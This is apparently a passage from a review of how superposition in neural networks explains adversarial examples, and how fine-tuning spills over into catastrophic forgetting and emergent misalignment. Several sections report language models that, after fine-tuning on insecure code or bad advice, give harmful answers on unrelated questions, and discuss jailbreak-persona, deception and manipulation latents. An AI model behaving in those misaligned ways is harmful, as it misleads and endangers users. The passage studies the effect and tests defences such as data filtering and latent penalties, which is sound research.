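When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class a direction perpendicular to all the others, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. Adding classes without adding dimensions made the network steadily less robust. When the researchers forced one class to stay perpendicular to the rest, attacks that turned one of the other classes into another did not change the inputs for the perpendicular class.

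The attacks also matched the form the overlaps predicted. The changes an attack algorithm found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with the theoretically best changes, compared with about 0 for random ones.

In this network, an input that doesn't match a feature can still set it off. An altered input can make a class look strongest when it is not, and the controls show that overlap causes this. However, the researchers searched for these inputs, and the network still classified more than 95 percent of normal inputs correctly.

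The theory also explains why an adversarial example for one network often fools another. Stevinson and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random seeds. When the classes were uncorrelated, each network arranged the class directions differently, and only 5 percent of attacks on one network also worked on another. The figure rose to 98 percent when correlations between the classes forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement.

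### Image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues then tested vision transformers, which are transformers that process images. They trained them to sort small pictures into ten classes and forced the information through a narrow layer just before the output. If attacks exploit overlap between class directions, an attack that makes the classifier label a truck as a car should also change the scores of other classes whose directions overlap with those two. In one attack of this kind, the altered pixels also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

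The predicted and actual effects on the uninvolved classes had a correlation of 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. Some attacks still succeeded with ten dimensions, so strong overlap between the classes is not necessary for adversarial examples. The researchers accept this and argue only that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial examples. Features in earlier layers may also overlap, but the main experiments did not measure them.

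Classifiers without a narrow layer can behave the same way. Strong weight decay, which also favored shared directions in the Wikipedia networks, confined most of the variation in a 384-dimensional layer to six dimensions. The correlation rose from 0.14 with the weakest weight decay to 0.79 with the strongest.

Gorton and Lewis used SAEs to study the inner layers of ResNet18, an image classifier. Adversarial images activated more latents than ordinary images did. Near the output, a strong attack raised the average number of active latents from 126 to 351, while a weaker attack raised it only to 128. This fits the idea that attacks switch on features whose properties are absent from the picture. But the researchers trained the SAEs on the classifier's normal activations, so unusual activations may also switch on many latents that don't match the classifier's own features.

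None of these experiments used a language model. Adversarial inputs may work differently in language models because an attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly but can only change text by whole tokens.

### Does a robust network need less superposition?

If superposition makes a network vulnerable to attacks, then training the network to resist them might reduce its superposition. The usual method is adversarial training, which trains the network on altered inputs. Gorton and Lewis found that this reduced the number of features per dimension in their toy networks. The average overlap was about twice as high in the ordinary networks as in the robust ones.

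Gorton and Lewis also compared ordinary and robust versions of ResNet18. With the same number of active latents, SAEs reconstructed the activations of the more robust versions more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition and could not think of another explanation. But the activations of a network that represents fewer features could also be easier to reconstruct, whether or not those features overlap.

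Elimadi (2026) suggests in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* that robust networks represent fewer features. In one experiment, a toy network received 30 strong features and 70 weak ones. Adversarial training made the network drop exactly the 70 weak features at every level of sparsity tested. An ordinary network kept all 100 at the two sparsest levels.

The design makes this result unsurprising. The weak features had a strength of at most 0.2, while the alterations had a total size of around 1, enough to erase or fake a weak feature. The network may have dropped these features because an attacker could easily change them directly, not because they overlapped with others. In that case, reduced superposition would be partly a by-product of robustness and not the reason for it.

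Other evidence suggests that robust networks do not always have less superposition. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimated the "effective" number of features from how evenly a layer's activity is spread across an SAE's latents. The number is 100 if 100 latents share the activity equally, but much lower if a few of them account for most of it. In toy networks, this estimate correlated at 0.94 with a measure taken directly from the weights.

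In image classifiers, the effect of adversarial training depended on the task and the size of the network. The effective number of features as much as doubled when a network had to distinguish two classes, but fell by up to 60 percent with ten classes. Very narrow networks lost features on every task, while the widest gained them even with ten classes. These results could be consistent with Gorton and Lewis's ResNet18 results, because their classifier had to distinguish 1,000 categories.

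The gains are evidence against a simple rule that more superposition makes a network more vulnerable. Overlap could still be a cause, because the estimate counts features without measuring the angles between them, and a wide layer may have room for more features without much more overlap. Bereska and colleagues also warn that the estimate changes with the SAE's settings, so it is more reliable for comparing networks than for deciding whether any one of them has more features than dimensions.

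## Does training on one subject disturb features that are not in use?

The previous sections covered how active features affect the readouts of others when the network's weights are fixed. Further training changes those weights. According to the fourth claim in the simple picture, training on one subject should not change unused features.

### What one training step changes

Each training step nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss on the current text. Suppose a layer multiplies its input vector x by a weight matrix W and adds the result to the residual stream. Suppose also that the loss would fall if the stream contained more of feature j. A step of gradient descent then changes the weights by

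ΔW = η wⱼxᵀ

where η is a small positive number. On another input, x′, the new weights change the readout of feature i by

Δrᵢ = η (x · x′)(wᵢ · wⱼ)

This formula does not include the strength of feature i on the training text. The feature's readout changes unless the two feature directions are perpendicular to each other or the two inputs are perpendicular to each other. The accidental connections described earlier came from the same kind of product, an overlap between inputs times an overlap between outputs.

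If feature i had a neuron to itself, training would not disturb it while it was inactive. When a ReLU neuron's input is below zero, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so a training step doesn't change them. In superposition, features share neurons, so training on feature j can change weights that feature i also uses.

If the change to feature i worsened predictions on the training texts, later steps would tend to reverse it. But if feature i matters only for other texts, nothing in the loss reverses the change.

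The effect may still be small. Suppose training raises the readout of feature j by 1 on the training text. If the two directions overlap by 0.2, and x · x′ is half as large as x · x, the readout of feature i on the new input rises by only 0.1. The readout would need a larger overlap, or many small effects with the same sign, to pass a threshold of 0.5. A negative overlap would lower the readout, which could hide feature i when it is active.

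### Narrow training with broad effects

The best-known example of training on one subject affecting others is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model (training it further on a smaller dataset) makes it behave harmfully on subjects the dataset doesn't cover. Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions and 6 percent of the time on a wider set of 48. Presenting the same code as material for a security course largely removed the effect.

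Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, propose that overlap is the cause. In their derivation, fine-tuning on insecure code adds α d_insecure to the activation vector, where d_insecure is the direction of an insecure-code feature and α is a number. The readout of any other feature j then changes by

α (dⱼ · d_insecure)

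They call this gradient spillover. If feature j represents something harmful and its direction is close to d_insecure, fine-tuning strengthens that feature too. The derivation ignores the weights, so it omits the factor x · x′. That factor matters here because the questions that reveal misalignment, such as "hey I feel bored", look nothing like requests for code.

### Measuring the distance to harmful features

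To test their explanation, Minegishi and colleagues fine-tuned five open models on secure or insecure code. They asked each model eight questions, and GPT-4o scored the answers for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it was reasonably coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

They used published SAEs to estimate the features. For code, they showed the model each example followed by a request to classify it as secure or insecure, then selected the 100 latents whose activity correlated best with each label. They similarly chose 100 toxic latents using texts with high and low toxicity scores. They measured closeness as the average of the highest cosine similarities between the latents in one group and those in the other.

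| Model | Similarity of secure and toxic latents | Similarity of insecure and toxic latents | Misaligned answers after secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.047 | 0.209 | 56 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.044 | 0.173 | 16 | 63 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.051 | 0.139 | 0 | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.045 | 0.303 | 11 | 35 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.076 | 0.168 | 11 | 81 |

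In every model, the insecure latents were closer to the toxic latents than the secure latents were. The secure latents were about as close as expected by chance. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the highest overlap between one random direction and 100 others averages about 0.05.

Bad health, career and legal advice gave similar results in Gemma 2 2B. The latents for bad advice had a similarity of 0.25 to 0.28 to the toxic ones, compared with about 0.05 for good advice. The difference between harmful and harmless data appeared in nearly all layers of the three models the researchers examined layer by layer. During fine-tuning on insecure code, the activations of Gemma 2 2B moved towards both the insecure and the toxic latents while the number of misaligned answers rose.

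However, similarity does not predict the amount of misalignment very well. The two rise together within the Gemma family, but Llama has the highest similarity and gave fewer misaligned answers than gpt-oss, whose similarity is much lower. With secure code, the smallest Gemma model gave 56 misaligned answers and the largest gave none, even though the secure-code latents were no closer to the toxic ones in the smallest model than in the largest.

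The measure may also exaggerate the overlap. A latent in both the insecure and the toxic group has a similarity of 1 with itself, and Minegishi and colleagues do not mention excluding such latents. In Gemma 2 2B, 17 shared latents out of 100 would be enough to raise the average from 0.047 to 0.209. Some latents could also represent a general judgment that the content is bad, because activations were recorded after asking the model to classify the example. However, automatic descriptions of several insecure latents mention ordinary programming topics, such as file paths and user permissions.

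### Filtering the training data

Minegishi and colleagues also used closeness to toxic latents to filter training data. They mixed secure and insecure code, removed the half of the examples closest to the toxic latents, and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the rest:

| Training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| All examples | 87 |
| Random half removed | 84 |
| Half removed, as chosen by a language model | 59 |
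| Half closest to toxic latents removed | 57 |

The same filter reduced the number from 62 to 27 in Gemma 2 9B, while random removal reduced it to 53.

The filter works, but this doesn't show that spillover causes misalignment. The 57 misaligned answers nearly match the 56 after training on secure code alone, so the filter may simply have removed most of the insecure examples. But the model trained on the filtered data predicted insecure code slightly better than the one trained on a random half, which suggests that many insecure examples remained. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is mainly correlational. They did not test whether changing the distance between two features changes misalignment.

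### Personas that help with the training task

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) offer a different explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o, then compared the latents' activity before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code. They then used steering to find the ten latents that controlled misalignment most strongly among the 1,000 whose activity rose most.

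The strongest latent, which the researchers call "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters and to prompts meant to get around a model's safety training by giving it a persona. Steering towards it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine latents respond to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

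Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learned these personas during pretraining. A persona that gives bad advice makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more likely, so strengthening it lowers the loss. The same persona also affects the model's answers on other subjects, so the model behaves badly there too. In this account, fine-tuning strengthens the harmful feature directly, whether or not that feature's direction overlaps with any other's.

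The fourth claim concerns features that stay inactive during training. When Wang and colleagues looked only at activity on the fine-tuning data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were among the 100 latents whose activity increased most. These latents were therefore in use during training, even though a person might say the data was about car repair or computer code. If they represent real features of the model, emergent misalignment is a poor example of damage to unused features.

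Later work found similar latents in other models and showed that fine-tuning can weaken useful features as well as strengthen harmful ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after harmful fine-tuning. Latents related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while those related to safety and the assistant's identity became weaker. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* describes an "assistant persona" latent whose activity fell more than that of any other latent. Steering towards it brought misalignment below 1 percent in all the misaligned models tested.

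The changes are also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues almost completely realigned a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on 120 examples of secure code. Fine-tuning on correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5 percent of answers misaligned. The training on insecure code evidently hadn't erased whatever supported good behaviour.

### Accidental overlap or related meaning?

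The overlap between insecure and toxic latents may reflect related meanings rather than a shortage of dimensions. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that insecure code lies near toxic language because the two occur together in informal online forums, much like "December" and "Christmas" in the Wikipedia networks.

The security-course experiment also favors related meaning over accidental interference as the explanation. If strengthening an insecure-code feature had affected other features by accident, the effect should have been similar whatever the stated purpose of the code. But in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, Nadaf did not find fewer misaligned answers after training on the security-course version. The rate was 4.5 to 8.0 percent, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 percent after training on insecure code without that stated purpose.

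Nadaf did find a difference at the first training step. For each dataset, Nadaf calculated how much that step would raise the model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones on unrelated questions. The calculated increase was about 7 percent larger for insecure code than for the same code with an educational purpose.

However, harmless conversations had a larger effect than insecure code, relative to the size of the step. The cosine similarity between the training step and the direction of change that would most increase the preference was 0.023 for harmless conversations and 0.019 for insecure code. For a random change to the weights, it was about 0.000003. This is good evidence that training on one subject affects the model's behavior on others from the first step. But most of the effect has little to do with the harmfulness of the data, and Nadaf could not explain what causes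 it.

Nadaf looked for persona directions by giving the model the same responses twice, describing the speaker once as reckless and once as careful. Because the responses were identical, the difference in activations should reflect the description of the speaker. Four unrelated subjects, including code and medical advice, produced overlapping sets of directions, and these directions existed before any harmful fine-tuning.

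When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 percent. Adding the persona directions to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the bad advice in its training data, so the model may have lost the ability to represent a reckless speaker at all.

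Another of Nadaf's experiments is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of spillover. Nadaf trained only the weights that write to the residual stream, and removed the part of each gradient that would write along the persona directions. If misalignment came from updates that partly pointed along those directions, this should have reduced it. The misalignment rate was 26.6 percent with this restriction and 26.7 percent without it. The updates may have changed the inputs to later layers, whose existing weights then activated the persona.

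A better test would compare pairs of features with equally large overlaps, some related in meaning and others not. Researchers could fine-tune a model on one feature of each pair and measure how much the other changes. If accidental packing causes the spread, unrelated features should change as much as related ones. Researchers could also repeat the test in models trained from different random seeds, since accidental overlaps should differ between them. None of the papers discussed here reports such a test. Similar persona latents recur in several model families, which points towards related meaning as the cause, but those families probably learned from similar text.

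### Blocking harmful latents during training

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent misalignment by limiting changes to a few latents. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on bad financial advice and used steering to find 20 latents in layer 20 that could both cause and reduce misalignment. They then started again from the original model and added a penalty to the training loss:

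λ × the average of Σ (harmful change in latent k)²

The harmful change is how far a latent's activity has moved in the direction associated with misalignment, compared with a frozen copy of the original model on the same text. Changes in the other direction are not penalized. A larger λ makes the penalty stricter.

Without the penalty, about 40 percent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The strictest penalty reduced this to 2.8 percent but made 12 percent of answers incoherent. Penalizing the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment when the researchers fine-tuned the model on other subjects. Averaged over six subjects, a less strict penalty reduced misalignment by 93 percent, raised incoherence by 2.7 percentage points and lowered performance on the training task by about 4 percent. Penalizing randomly chosen latents did not have a comparable effect.

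These results suggest that harmful fine-tuning on different subjects strengthens many of the same directions. They also show that the model can learn to give bad advice on one subject without strengthening those directions much.

When training continued for several epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned, even with a strict penalty. Ustaomeroglu and Qu considered three explanations:

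- The meaning of the latents could have changed. The SAE still reconstructed the activations well, which makes this less likely.
- Later layers could have learned to get around the penalty. But misalignment also returned when the researchers froze every layer after layer 20.
- Other directions in layer 20 could have taken over. A new search found further latents there that could control misalignment, and penalizing both sets kept misalignment lower.

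The third explanation fits best and is compatible with both accounts of why misalignment spreads. If a harmful persona lowers the training loss, training will tend to produce another representation of it. If misalignment is a side effect of overlap, strengthening the target features further could also strengthen harmful features that the penalty doesn't cover.

### Losing general abilities

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at tasks it could do before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The standard explanation is distribution shift. The model learns to give outputs that suit the new data, and these changes carry over to inputs that need different outputs.

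Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, propose a more detailed mechanism based on superposition. Their argument has four steps:

1. The original training data cover many subjects, which keeps features sparse enough for nearly perpendicular directions.
2. Narrow fine-tuning data activate some features together much more often. The interference between them then makes up a larger part of the loss.
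3. Merging the directions of features that always occur together removes this interference and frees space for other features.
4. On a general task, only one of the merged features may be present. The network can no longer represent it separately, and the resulting error can make a wrong token score higher than the right one.

This error can be large. In the earlier example of two words that share a direction, both features have a readout of 0.5 when only one is present, so the absent one appears half active.

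This argument extends Elhage and colleagues' finding that correlated features in toy networks sometimes merged when there was too little space. But it rests on strong assumptions. Chen and colleagues use the loss for reconstructing a list of features, whereas language models learn to predict tokens. They also assume that each feature has its own row in an idealized weight matrix, and that features active together have equal strength and importance. Their main experiments do not measure whether real features activate together more often or whether their directions merge.

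Some evidence suggests that directions are fairly stable during fine-tuning. Aneja, Mittal and colleagues found in *Intrinsic Guardrails* that the arrangement of personality traits in activation space was "highly stable" between aligned models and their misaligned versions. This doesn't rule out merging among other features, or during longer training on different kinds of data.

### Fourteen tasks in three model families

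Chen and colleagues used their theory to design a new training loss, AEGIS. For each token in a set of general texts, it measures the differences between the score of the correct next token and the scores of competing tokens. It penalizes fine-tuning that changes these differences too much or causes a competing token to score higher than the correct one.

The researchers tested AEGIS on Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B with 14 fine-tuning tasks in language understanding, mathematics, code, logic and following instructions. They measured general ability as average accuracy on 44 other benchmarks. They mainly compared AEGIS with ordinary fine-tuning on the same mixture of task data and general texts.

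AEGIS gave higher general accuracy in all 42 combinations of model and task. The improvement averaged about 2 percentage points and ranged from 0.1 to 5.9. For instance, when the task was school mathematics, Mistral's general accuracy rose from 39.1 to 42.9 percent and its mathematics accuracy rose from 37.5 to 41.8 percent. AEGIS also outperformed six other methods in most comparisons.

To connect these gains to the theory, Chen and colleagues counted how often fine-tuning made a competing token overtake the correct one. On three tasks, AEGIS caused 26 to 35 percent fewer of these reversals than the other methods did on average. But its loss directly penalizes these reversals, so it should reduce them whatever their cause.

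The counts are also hard to interpret. The number of competitors ahead after fine-tuning should equal the number before, plus new reversals, minus those that fine-tuning corrected. For ordinary fine-tuning on mathematics, this gives about 15.1 million, but the reported number is 4.4 million. The counts include only the top half of competing tokens, which may explain some of the discrepancy if the tokens in that half changed during training.

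AEGIS constrains the model's outputs, so its success is consistent with both distribution shift and interference. The two explanations are compatible, since interference could be one of the ways outputs shift, but they lead to different predictions about which abilities suffer. If interference is responsible, the most damage should occur where features overlap most with those in the training data, even when the texts have little in common. Chen and colleagues did not test this prediction.

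A common remedy is to mix general texts into the fine-tuning data, but their theory suggests that these texts can protect a feature only if some of them activate it. If a feature is active on one text in a million, the mix needs about 3 million randomly chosen texts for a 95 percent chance of activating it at least once. Rarely active features are therefore the hardest to protect this way.

### Changing a single fact

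Knowledge editing changes one fact in a trained model while trying to leave everything else alone. Many methods treat a weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key, such as a vector for the Eiffel Tower, into a value that describes it. The smallest change that gives key k a new value v is

ΔW = (v − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

For another key, k′, this changes the value by (v − Wk)(k · k′)/(k · k). The edit leaves the other fact unchanged only if the two keys are perpendicular. If the keys have equal lengths and a cosine similarity of 0.1, the other fact's value shifts by a tenth of the correction. One such shift may be harmless, but a thousand with random signs would typically add up to about three full corrections. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) argued that this kind of overlap explains why editing one fact disturbs others.

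One response is to find the weights most relevant to a task and change only those. Chen and colleagues argue that this can reduce the damage but not eliminate it, because the selected weights also serve other features. In their experiments, a method that froze half the parameters usually preserved general ability slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning, but not as well as AEGIS.

Removing a feature by editing weights can be difficult too. Nadaf tried to remove the persona directions from the writing weights of an already misaligned model. Afterwards, a push of the same size along those directions still increased the model's preference for misaligned answers, and about 97 percent of the persona signal remained in the activations. The method may have targeted the wrong weights, since the part it edited overlapped only slightly more than chance with the changes that produced misalignment.
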